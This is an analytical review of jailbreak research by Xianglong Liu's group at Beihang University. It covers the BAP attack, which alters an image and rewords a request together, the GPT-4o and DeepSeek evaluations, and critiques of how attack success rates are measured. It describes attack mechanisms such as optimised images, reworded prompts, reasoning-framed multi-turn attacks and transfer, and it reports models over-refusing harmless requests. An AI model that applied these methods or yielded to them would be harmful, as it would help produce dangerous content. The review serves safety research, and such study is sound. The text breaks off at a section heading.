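# Jailbreak research from Xianglong Liu's group at Beihang University

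## The group and how jailbreaks are tested

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. Safety training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. It usually works when the request is plain, but less well when the same request is disguised, spread over a conversation, or placed partly inside a picture. Developers and outside researchers attack models to find these weaknesses before others do, a practice called red teaming.

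Xianglong Liu (Liu Xianglong in Chinese order) is the senior author in a group at Beihang University in Beijing that publishes such attacks. Aishan Liu, an associate professor there, finished a doctorate at Beihang in 2021 under Xianglong Liu and Wei Li. Zonghao Ying is the first author of the group's main jailbreak papers, two from 2024 and two from 2025. One of the 2024 papers introduced BAP (Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt), an attack that changes an image and the text beside it together. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024), by Ying, Liu and colleagues, tests OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly against existing attacks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), by Ying, Zheng and colleagues, studies the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other 2025 paper is on RACE (Reasoning-Augmented Conversation), an attack that works over several turns of conversation. RACE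 recasts a harmful request as a harmless-looking reasoning task, using a language model's general ability to reason to get around its safety training. R1, one of the DeepSeek models, is a reasoning model in the narrower sense that its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Dacheng Tao of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is the group's most regular outside partner. Their connection goes back to at least 2020, when Aishan Liu was a visiting student with Tao in Sydney. The 360 AI Security Lab, part of a Chinese security company, joined in 2025 and supplied two of the DeepSeek paper's nine authors.

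### From adversarial examples to jailbreaks

Before it studied jailbreaks, the group worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and mentions 2004 work on spam filters. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to build such inputs against neural networks, and image classifiers became the usual target.

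The Beihang group has also tested attacks in the physical world. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) printed small metal objects that made X-ray detectors, including a commercial inspection machine, overlook a prohibited item in the same bag. Xianglong Liu's profile at Beihang University lists a 2026 paper on physical adversarial examples and another paper, with Ying, Aishan Liu and Tao, on attacks against image generators.

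An adversarial example causes a model to make an error. If it makes a detector miss a knife in a bag, anyone who knows what is in the bag can count the miss. A jailbreak need not cause that kind of error. The model may process the request correctly and write a fluent, accurate reply. The failure is that it answered at all, and a more accurate reply makes the outcome worse. There are no labels in advance to show which replies are failures, so somebody has to judge them, and this causes much of the trouble with jailbreak statistics. Ying and colleagues overstate the contrast in the GPT-4o paper when they write that a jailbreak lets an attacker make the model "do anything". Their own tests score each request separately, and many requests fail.

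Jailbreak research kept the older field's terms for what an attacker knows almost unchanged. In white-box testing, the attacker has access to the model's internals. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to find the worst case. In black-box testing, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary chatbot customer does. Transfer connects the two, because the attacker builds an attack on one model, typically an open one, and then uses it on another. The X-ray study used transfer to attack detectors, treating their internals as unknown. For the GPT-4o paper, Ying and colleagues prepared some of their text attacks on Meta's open model Llama 2, because OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's internals.

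### Why a second input channel matters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is a kind of multimodal model, the broader term for any model with more than one kind of input or output, including speech. Builders commonly start with a trained language model and add an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers. They then train a small connecting part, the projector, to map those numbers into the space where the language model represents words, so that it can process the picture and text together.

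A vision-language model gets its refusals from its language model, which learned them from text. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out that the training that connects the language model to the image encoder usually has no safety stage of its own and contains few harmful images. To test how well the refusals carry over to images, they collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, blood and the like, generated a caption for each, and gave three open models either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat refused about 87% of the gun captions but under 6% of the gun pictures. LLaVA-1.6 refused 52% of the captions and 2% of the pictures.

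The task was only to describe the harmful content, and describing a cigarette does little harm, so the absolute numbers are a poor measure of danger. The gap between caption and picture is harder to dismiss. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the model's internal representation of a picture lies some distance from that of a caption with the same meaning, and that the layers that trigger a refusal for the caption fail to trigger one for the picture. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports a compatible result, that about 70% of unsafe instructions registered internally as safe when an image was attached.

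Newer models still have the problem. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. In 37% of the 200 failures they read, the reply did not address the dangerous thing in the picture. In the other 63%, it did, for instance by correctly naming a firearm, but helped anyway. Some of these failures involved a harmless text and picture that together made a harmful request. Safety training therefore has to cover harm that is in the text, in the picture, or only in the combination, and examples of the last kind are presumably the hardest to collect.

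Adding an image can also make models refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to requests and changed nothing else. Three of the four commercially hosted models they tested refused far more requests that sound risky but are harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on these requests rose from 12% to 63%. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model from the previous paragraph, also became more cautious, with its refusal rate on the harmless requests rising by about 30 points, even though it can miss what a picture shows.

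If researchers compare an image attack with the same request sent as text alone, the difference combines the effect of the attack with the effect of attaching any image at all. A plain request sent with a blank image would be a better comparison, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the usual safety tests do not isolate the effect of attaching an image.

### What an attack success rate measures

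Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the model's reply counts as harmful:

attack success rate = harmful replies ÷ requests

The no-attack rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply when testers make them plainly, without a jailbreak. In an invented example, 10 of 100 harmful requests get a harmful reply without the jailbreak, and 40 do with it. The no-attack rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 40%, so the attack has added 30 percentage points. A paper that reports only the 40% overstates the attack's effect, because that figure includes failures that happen without the jailbreak.

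Authors do not always distinguish the attack success rate from the no-attack rate. In the DeepSeek paper, Ying and colleagues also use "attack success rate" for results on plain requests, which is really a no-attack rate. A high no-attack rate can mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a critique from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 requests on which models had no-attack rates of 31% to 52%. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

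The judge is the word list, model or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. A word list takes the least work to run. It searches for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology, and treats every reply without one as a successful attack, so a refusal in unusual words counts as a success. Ying and colleagues compared four judges in the GPT-4o paper. For plain requests about health advice, the word list gave an attack success rate of 80.0% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself, judging from both the request and the reply, gave 1.6%. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, gave zero, but Ying and colleagues think it sets the bar for a successful jailbreak too high. ChatGPT also gave zero here, though they found that it elsewhere counted a bare apology as a successful jailbreak. They rely mainly on GPT-4o's verdicts, which seems the best of the four options, though it is hardly neutral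 because GPT-4o is judging its own replies.

Even a decent judge distorts the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the judge in the invented example catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, it counts 9 + 9 = 18 failures without an attack, where the real number is 10, and 36 + 6 = 42 with the attack, where the real number is 40. The measured gain is 24 points, while the true gain is 30. If the attack also makes the model's replies odd or garbled, so that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the count under attack becomes 36 + 18 = 54 and the measured gain rises to 36 points, although the model's safety hasn't changed. Judge errors can distort comparisons between models in the same way. Chouldechova and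 colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail on half of all requests and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

Success rates also depend on the number of tries. Models usually give a different reply each time, and some papers count a request as a success if any one of many replies is harmful. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. One real comparison gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high level of randomness, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier large study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, the judge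 and the no-attack rate, and rates reported without these details are even harder to compare across papers.

### The public test sets

The requests themselves mostly come from public collections:

- AdvBench holds 520 harmful requests in text, and most research on text jailbreaks uses it.
- HarmBench combines harmful requests with a trained classifier that serves as judge; Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to score replies in their blank-image tests.
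- RedTeam-2K has 2,000 harmful text requests, partly from older collections, with no attack added.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs questions with images that carry the harmful subject, across 13 kinds of risk.

Two different test sets are called SafeBench, and the Beihang group has used both. Gong and colleagues published the first in 2023 with FigStep, an attack that puts the request in the image as written words instead of in the text prompt. The GPT-4o paper uses this set. The Beihang group published the second in *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 2,300 image-text pairs, 100 for each of 23 risk scenarios, and the DeepSeek paper draws on it. The SafeBench scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's vision-language model are therefore based on different requests.

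The Beihang set also includes a jury of five language models that discuss each reply until they agree on a verdict. Ying and colleagues argue that word lists miss context, that a single model has its own biases, and that human judges are expensive and disagree according to culture and background. A jury may well average out some of the biases of single models, but it will not remove errors that all five share. Language models also helped build the rest of the set by proposing risk scenarios, writing 1,000 candidate requests for each, and scoring the candidates to select the best 100.

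A third name that could cause confusion is *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a set of 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions in Chinese and English. The model picks an answer from a list, so there is no jailbreak and no attack success rate to report.

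## The 2024 attack on images and text together

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed BAP because most earlier attacks on vision-language models changed only the image, either by writing the harmful request into it or by adjusting its pixels, and left the accompanying text unchanged. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, they argue that this limits such attacks, because the model answers from image and text jointly. For instance, a model may refuse when the image is unrelated to the question.

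BAP therefore changes both the image and the text. The attacker first alters an ordinary image so that the model tends to answer agreeably whatever the request. The image isn't tailored to a particular harmful subject, so the attacker can reuse it. The attacker then keeps the image fixed while a second language model rewords the request, using the target's refusals as feedback. The attacker needs access to a model's internals to alter the image, but only its replies to reword the request. Ying and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between the model's learned tendencies to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, with the image favouring the first, but they do not test this explanation directly.

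They tested BAP on three small open models, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The requests covered 13 categories and came from AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench (which the paper calls "SafetyBench"). They compared BAP with two attacks that change only the image. One, published with MM-SafetyBench, combines a picture of the harmful subject with written words. The other, by Qi and colleagues, adjusts an image's pixels using text from one category of harm. ChatGPT judged the replies, and three volunteers checked its verdicts. The volunteers saw the request and its category but not the attack inputs.

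### The results by category

On MiniGPT-4, BAP's attack success rate averaged 68.17%, compared with 47.76% for the MM-SafetyBench attack and 44.01% for Qi and colleagues' attack. The rate was already 37.41% with no attack, though the breakdown by category makes that figure less alarming.

Five of the 13 categories concern advice or politics: legal opinions, financial advice, health consultation, political lobbying and government decisions. MiniGPT-4 was counted as failing on 83% to 92% of plain requests in these categories. For the three kinds of advice, the main test was whether the reply carried a disclaimer or risk warning. For the two political categories, it was whether the model avoided politics. A sensible answer to a health question could therefore count as a jailbreak if it lacked a warning. BAP had little room to raise these rates and added about 3.5 points on average.

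The other eight categories cover matters such as fraud, malware and physical harm. There the average rose from 5.3% to 53.1%. Averaging the eight categories separately for each model gives a clearer picture than the overall scores:

| Average over the eight categories | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 5.3% | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack | 15.6% | 44.2% | 30.4% |
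| MM-SafetyBench attack | 20.4% | 58.1% | 45.6% |
| BAP | 53.1% | 72.7% | 53.0% |

So the overall average overstates how often BAP produced something harmful on MiniGPT-4, and understates how much it changed the model's behaviour. BAP's lead over the stronger rival also varied widely between models, at 33 points on MiniGPT-4 but only 7 on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA, the MM-SafetyBench attack scored higher than BAP in six of the 13 categories, including all five on advice and politics.

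The paper's abstract gives a bigger lead, 29.03 points on average. That number comes out exactly if one averages all the rival results for the three models and subtracts them from BAP's average. But two thirds of those results come from a test that puts the rivals at a disadvantage: Ying and colleagues built the rivals' images for one category, illegal activity or hate speech, and then used them on requests from all 13. They wanted to show that BAP's image works for any subject, which is a fair thing to test. BAP's wording, however, was still tailored to each request. If one counts only the rival images made for the right category, BAP's lead falls to about 14 points. (This corrects a slip in the paper, which gives the MM-SafetyBench attack's average on LLaVA as 69.21%. Its 13 entries average 73.45%.)

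### What the image and the wording each contributed

Ying and colleagues tested each half of the attack separately on MiniGPT-4 in three categories. For illegal activity, the rate was 2.1% with no attack, 9.5% with the altered image and the plain request, 47.8% with the reworded request and an ordinary picture of a panda, and 59.0% with the altered image and the reworded request together. For physical harm, the corresponding rates were 8.7%, 21.4%, 41.6% and 56.5%. For legal opinions, the rate was between 83% and 90% in all four conditions.

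The image and the wording both helped, but the wording accounted for most of the gain. Even a simple paraphrase by a language model, used with the altered image, raised the rate for illegal activity from 9.5% to 30.9%. This is slightly awkward for a paper whose main novelty is the combination, although the image still added a meaningful 11 to 15 points in the two harmful categories.

The way BAP finds its wording also affects the measurement. ChatGPT both reworded the requests and judged whether the replies were harmful, and BAP stopped as soon as ChatGPT classified a reply as harmful. With a first attempt and up to five revisions, ChatGPT had up to six chances per request to mistake a harmless reply for a success. If all six replies were harmless and ChatGPT had an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one, BAP would still record a success for 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of requests. The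 real error was presumably much smaller, since the volunteers checked the replies, but Ying and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers disagreed with ChatGPT. They also don't mention giving the two rivals a comparable number of tries.

### A rerun by another team

*JPS* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Tsinghua University, used BAP as a baseline for its own attack. The team tested BAP on a larger version of MiniGPT-4 and on two newer open models, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. On MM-SafetyBench, BAP succeeded on 52% to 66% of requests, compared with 37% to 46% for plain requests. On HarmBench, which has no categories for ordinary advice, it succeeded on 56% to 61%, compared with 6% to 15%. The HarmBench gain of 46 to 50 points, depending on the model, is close to the 48 points BAP added in the eight harmful categories on MiniGPT-4. BAP's basic effect therefore seems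 real, and it extends to models Ying and colleagues did not test.

BAP's superiority over other attacks held up less well. The MM-SafetyBench attack beat BAP on both newer models, though on MM-SafetyBench's own test set, and Qi and colleagues' attack beat it on MiniGPT-4. PAIR, a text-only attack in which language models reword the request, did about as well as BAP overall, which fits the earlier finding that wording accounted for most of BAP's success.

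Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter measure of whether the reply gives the attacker what they requested. On HarmBench, BAP's scores fell to between 37% and 39%, while PAIR's stayed between 44% and 57%. Some replies to BAP's prompts opened agreeably and then went off topic. One reply to a request about spreading hateful conspiracy theories included suggestions for limiting the spread of harmful content. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing a model towards an agreeable opening can lead its reply away from the request.

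They had little reason to tune BAP well, since they were trying to show that their own attack was better, and it did come out ahead. Still, on InternVL2 their attack worked best when it used both image and text. Its success rate was 93.5%, but it fell to 18.5% without the altered image and to 80.5% without the added text. The image therefore mattered more than the text, the reverse of BAP. On MiniGPT-4, removing the image made almost no difference. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) likewise found that changing text and image together worked best, and that on some models, including Claude, changing only one could do worse than the plain request. The case for a joint attack looks sound, but whether the image or the text matters more seems to depend on the attack and the model.

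### Transfer to other models

Most attackers have no access to the internals of a commercial model, so BAP's practical importance depends on whether attacks made on one model also work on others. Ying and colleagues first tried attacks made on one of their open models against the other two. Success rates ranged from 54% to 65%, compared with 68% to 79% on the model the attack was made on and 37% to 43% with no attack.

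This appears to clash with a larger study published the following month, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on more than 40 open models. Each altered image worked on the model it was made for but showed "little-to-no transfer" to others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Making one image against eight models at once did not improve transfer.

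Attack images did transfer between near-identical models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, an attack image raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target raised the score to near the maximum on most targets. Schaeffer and colleagues say they largely failed to find transferable image attacks despite serious effort, but stress that they don't claim such attacks are impossible.

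The two results are compatible if BAP's wording transferred and its image mostly did not. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a reason to expect this. They imagine a model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input x, and w is the set of weights that reads it. A second model computes exactly the same function, but with its internal representation rotated. If an attacker changes the input itself, the effect on both models is identical. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the representation, the first model's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

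For a random rotation in H dimensions, the change that most damages the first model keeps, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength on the second, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096. It is also as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Text behaves like the first kind of attack, because models have learned to treat the same words similarly. Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave like the second kind, because each model's projector maps them into the language model's space in its own way. They made text attacks against pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, with no image attached. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the target. When they instead altered the representation after the projector, the attack transferred. They acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the mathematics is only an illustration,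 but the experiments are consistent with it.

Ying and colleagues didn't repeat their transfer tests with an ordinary image, so how much BAP's altered image contributed to those results is unknown. Some of its effect may have carried over, because attacks made on the other two models scored only 3 to 5 points lower on MiniGPT-4 than the 68% BAP reached with attacks made on MiniGPT-4 itself. That loss is smaller than the one caused by removing the altered image in the two harmful categories.

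The commercial tests were much smaller. Ying and colleagues tried three categories (illegal activity, malware and physical harm) and 50 related requests on Google's Gemini and three Chinese systems, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot. Success rates ranged from 32% to 48%, on average 22.5 points lower than on open models the attack had not been made for. They suspect that commercial developers add further safeguards, but the gap is hard to interpret because the open-model rates appear to cover all 13 categories, including the five in which almost everything counts as a success. They also report no success rates without the attack for the commercial models, so it is unclear how much BAP added. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the work under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, with the same 29.03-point lead in the abstract and GPT-4o among the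 commercial targets.

### Why an image weakens refusal, and what helps

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a model attacked with an image often notices that a request is harmful but still fails to refuse it. Another explanation for attacks like BAP is that the image stops the model from noticing the harm. Earlier studies had mostly moved the harmful content from the text to the image, so the model might have misunderstood the image. Wei and colleagues instead left the harmful request in the text and added an image.

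Harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three separate groups in the models' internal representations. If the models had misclassified the jailbreaks as harmless requests, those two groups should have overlapped. Many of the harmful replies also contained safety warnings. As a causal test, Wei and colleagues shifted the representations of refused requests towards the jailbreak group, and 68% to 80% of the refusals turned into harmful replies.

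Most of the Qwen3-VL-8B failures that Xiao and colleagues read fit this account. But in over a third, the reply never addressed the danger, so some failures probably still occur because the model doesn't detect harm that appears only in the picture.

Even a blank image raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version of LLaVA in the BAP tests, by 28 points on one set of harmful requests. The commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested instead became more cautious with a blank image. Ying and colleagues report no separate result for a plain request with an ordinary picture, so some of BAP's gain on LLaVA may come from attaching any picture.

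Wei and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. It measures how far an image has moved the model's representation towards the jailbreak group, and removes that part of the movement if it is large. On LLaVA, the defence cut attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% for images combining a harmful picture and written keywords. For images with adjusted pixels, the closest match to the image part of BAP, success fell from 76.1% to 11.3%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, left success at 29.0% on the first test and cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 64.0% to 39.5%.

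The new defence requires access to the model's internals and does nothing against text-only attacks. Wei and colleagues' main tests don't include BAP. Correcting for the image would probably stop only part of that attack, since rewording alone raised the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 2% to 48% for illegal activity with an ordinary picture attached. Defences that work from outside the model have also had limited success against joint attacks. When Chen and colleagues tested their own attack against AdaShield, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 19.5% on MiniGPT-4 but stayed at 90% or more on both newer models.

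## Comparing models: GPT-4o in 2024 and DeepSeek in 2025

Two of the group's other papers use mostly existing attacks to compare how well models resist them. In the first, from June 2024, Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the month before, with GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier model for images and text. They ran seven known attacks on requests from four public test sets (AdvBench, RedTeam-2K, FigStep SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench) and scored about 8,000 replies with four judges.

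Five of the seven attacks used only text. One was a set of six jailbreak templates that circulate online. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for text that defeats one model, in this case Llama 2, and the same text is then used against other models. PAP rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, and the last text attack was BAP without its image. The other two were the image attacks published with FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

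### Plain requests and text attacks

GPT-4o was less safe than GPT-4V on plain requests from RedTeam-2K. With GPT-4o as the judge, which Ying and colleagues trust most, its rate of unsafe responses was higher in 15 of 16 categories and equal in the other. The average was 9.3%, compared with 4.7% for GPT-4V, and the gap was widest for physical harm (24.3% against 9.7%). Ying and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that broader training data makes a model more capable but harder to keep safe.

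Under most text attacks, GPT-4o was instead the safer model. BAP's text prompts had an 83.1% success rate on GPT-4V, the highest in the study's AdvBench tests, though BAP may again have had several tries per request. PAP's success rate was about 62% on both models.

The widely circulated templates scored 0%, lower than the same requests without a template. Ying and colleagues suspect that OpenAI detects the templates themselves. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It found that the model's voice mode refused most prompts containing a known template, even when the question in the prompt was what 1 + 1 equals. Such a filter would block familiar wording without making the model better at recognising harm.

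### How much the judge decides

The finding that GPT-4o was less safe on plain requests depends on the judge. These are the average no-attack rates on RedTeam-2K, with each of the 16 categories counting equally:

| Judge | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word list | 33.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 9.3% |

With ChatGPT as judge, GPT-4V is less safe than GPT-4o in all 16 categories. For illegal activity, the figures are 71.5% for GPT-4V and 18.5% for GPT-4o with ChatGPT as judge, but 1.3% and 5.9% with GPT-4o as judge.

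ChatGPT is probably wrong here. For illegal activity, only 5.2% of GPT-4V's replies lacked a phrase from the refusal word list, so at least 66% of the replies contained such a phrase and were still flagged by ChatGPT as harmful. Some entries on the list, such as the word "never", could also appear in a helpful reply. But ChatGPT also flagged 64.8% of GPT-4V's replies about malware, nearly all of which contained a refusal phrase, and only 10.0% of those about hate speech, most of which did not. ChatGPT seems to have largely counted refusals as jailbreaks. Unlike the GPT-4o judge, it was given only the reply and not the request.

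If GPT-4o, as the judge, favoured its own replies, the true gap between the models would be larger than reported. A bigger problem is that Ying and colleagues told it to pass only replies that were both harmless and relevant to the request. Read literally, that instruction counts a harmless but off-topic answer as a successful jailbreak. So the ranking seems more trustworthy than the exact rates.

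### Were the image attacks "largely ineffective"?

Ying and colleagues conclude that existing image attacks are "largely ineffective" against both models. Their results support this for GPT-4V but only partly for GPT-4o. The averages below use the GPT-4o judge and again leave out the five MM-SafetyBench categories on advice and politics.

| | GPT-4V, plain text | GPT-4V, image attack | GPT-4o, plain text | GPT-4o, image attack |
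|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FigStep, ten categories | 14.6% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 24.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, eight categories | 20.4% | 8.0% | 24.3% | 19.7% |

FigStep nearly halved the success rate on GPT-4V but raised it by about half on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o the rate rose in seven of the ten categories, including malware (14% to 48%), fraud (12% to 48%) and health advice (2% to 34%). It fell for illegal activity (48% to 22%), adult content (46% to 22%) and physical harm (10% to 4%). Each category has only 50 requests, but the rise for malware, from 7 successes to 24, is too large to be due to chance. The paper cites a rate of 3.6% for hate speech on GPT-4o as evidence that FigStep barely works, but the rate in its results table is 22%.

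The MM-SafetyBench attack fits the claim better, since it lowered the average for both models. Ying and colleagues again suspect that defences aimed at known attacks are the cause. Later blank-image tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that attaching any picture makes some commercial models more cautious. The GPT-4o study compared image attacks only with text-only prompts, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

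The choice of requests affects the measured rate of harmful replies about as much as the choice of judge. With the same judge, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 48% of plain requests about illegal activity in FigStep SafeBench, 5.9% in RedTeam-2K and 4.1% in MM-SafetyBench. Categories with the same name therefore differ in difficulty between test sets.

### The speech test and the claim to be first

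In a small speech test, Ying and colleagues took ten AdvBench requests from each of four categories and converted the plain version and four attack versions to speech. They submitted the audio through the ChatGPT app and judged the replies by hand. All 40 plain requests failed, as did the GCG and AutoDAN versions, which lost some of their symbols in the conversion. The persuasive rewordings were only somewhat less successful in speech than in text, with PAP falling from 87.5% to 80% and BAP's wording from 90% to 85%.

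With ten requests per category, one reply changes a category's rate by 10 points, so these small drops mean little. GPT-4o also sometimes agreed to help and then asked for more details. The attacks had only one turn, so no one supplied those details, and an attacker who continued the conversation might have succeeded more often.

Shen and colleagues had earlier tested 30 requests of their own and found success rates of 23.3% for plain spoken requests, 3.3% for known templates and 77.8% for requests set inside a fictional story. The plain rate is well above the Beihang group's zero, but the requests were different and both samples were tiny. Both teams found that natural-sounding persuasion works much better in speech than text written to be read on a screen. Neither team may have tested GPT-4o's ability to process audio directly. OpenAI only began releasing the model's native voice mode at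 the end of July 2024, so the app was probably still transcribing speech and passing the text to the model.

Ying and colleagues seem to have published the first jailbreak study of GPT-4o covering text, images and speech together. They present it more broadly, as the first rigorous evaluation of GPT-4o against jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues had published theirs a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI had already organised its own tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), external red teaming had four phases, starting with 10 people on early versions of the model and reaching 65 in the third phase. The early versions accepted audio from the first phase and images from the second.

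### DeepSeek on a Chinese test

For the second paper, from March 2025, Ying and colleagues wrote a test set called CNSafe because they thought existing ones neglected Chinese conditions. They based it on TC260-003, a Chinese document that sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. CNSafe has 3,100 requests, in Chinese and English, in five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The researchers did not score the last category because judging it takes specialist knowledge.

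CNSafe's first category includes subversion of state power as well as terrorism and violence, so developers outside China might allow some replies that count as unsafe on the benchmark.

GPT-4o and a large Qwen model served as judges, with people checking a sample. The no-attack rates for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its standard model V3 were:

| | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
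|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Rights infringement | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report that the models did worse in English than in Chinese by an average of 21.7 points, but the gap was 39.8 points for R1 and only 3.6 for V3. They also write that English was worse in every category, which is wrong for V3 on commercial misconduct.

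For the jailbreak version, language models rewrote 1,000 of the requests using familiar techniques, such as invented scenarios and indirect phrasing, and safety experts revised the results. People checked every reply from R1 and V3. V3 had been safer than R1 on plain requests but did worse on the jailbreaks. Its attack success rate was 95% to 100% in most categories, while R1's was typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Both models' rates were so high that the difference between them matters less than V3's caution on plain requests giving it almost no protection against jailbreaks.

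### Does visible reasoning make R1 less safe?

Ying and colleagues attribute R1's higher no-attack rate to its visible reasoning. They ran no test that isolates the effect of the reasoning, such as scoring R1's final answers with the reasoning removed or comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off. R1 and V3 share a base model but had different later training, and any part of that training could explain the gap.

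Visible reasoning doesn't explain Ying and colleagues' numbers very well. R1 shows its reasoning in both languages, yet its no-attack rate exceeded V3's by 49 points in English and only 13 in Chinese. An attacker could in principle use the reasoning to improve the next attempt, but plain requests involve no next attempt. If visible reasoning were the main weakness, R1 should presumably also have done worse than V3, a standard model, under jailbreaks, but it did better. Ying and colleagues nevertheless write that reasoning models had markedly higher rates than standard models under jailbreaks.

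The results for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model in the study, give them some support. They ran CNSafe on five rival Chinese models, and QwQ-32B had the highest average rate at 26.6%. The four standard models ranged from 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max to 18.9% for ByteDance's Doubao. These figures seem to cover only Chinese requests, since the paper puts R1 at 22.5% in this comparison. On that basis, V3 was safer than Doubao and less safe than the other three. It is unknown how the rivals would have done in English, where R1 failed most.

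The spread was much wider under jailbreaks. QwQ-32B exceeded 85% in nine categories, while Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9%, lower than its 3.9% on plain requests. Hunyuan's drop could come from a filter that detects the jailbreak wording, as with the templates on GPT-4o. Ying and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek neglected safety in training V3 cheaply, which is possible but untested.

### When a weak model looks safe

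Attacks on DeepSeek-VL2, the company's vision-language model, succeeded at most about 6% of the time in any category when the harmful subject was shown in a picture. But Ying and colleagues found that many of the replies were gibberish, such as endless repetitions of "the of", which the judge had classed as safe. Attacks that put the request in the image as written words succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on average, with a rate of 40% for economic harm. The paper attributes the low rates to poor image understanding, which means they could rise as the model improves.

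The paper also covers Janus-Pro-7B, a DeepSeek model that generates images. It produced inappropriate images for 43.7% of 671 prompts, slightly more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 39.9%. The difference was largest for sexual content, where the rates were 74% and 47%.

### Twenty-one models on Beihang SafeBench

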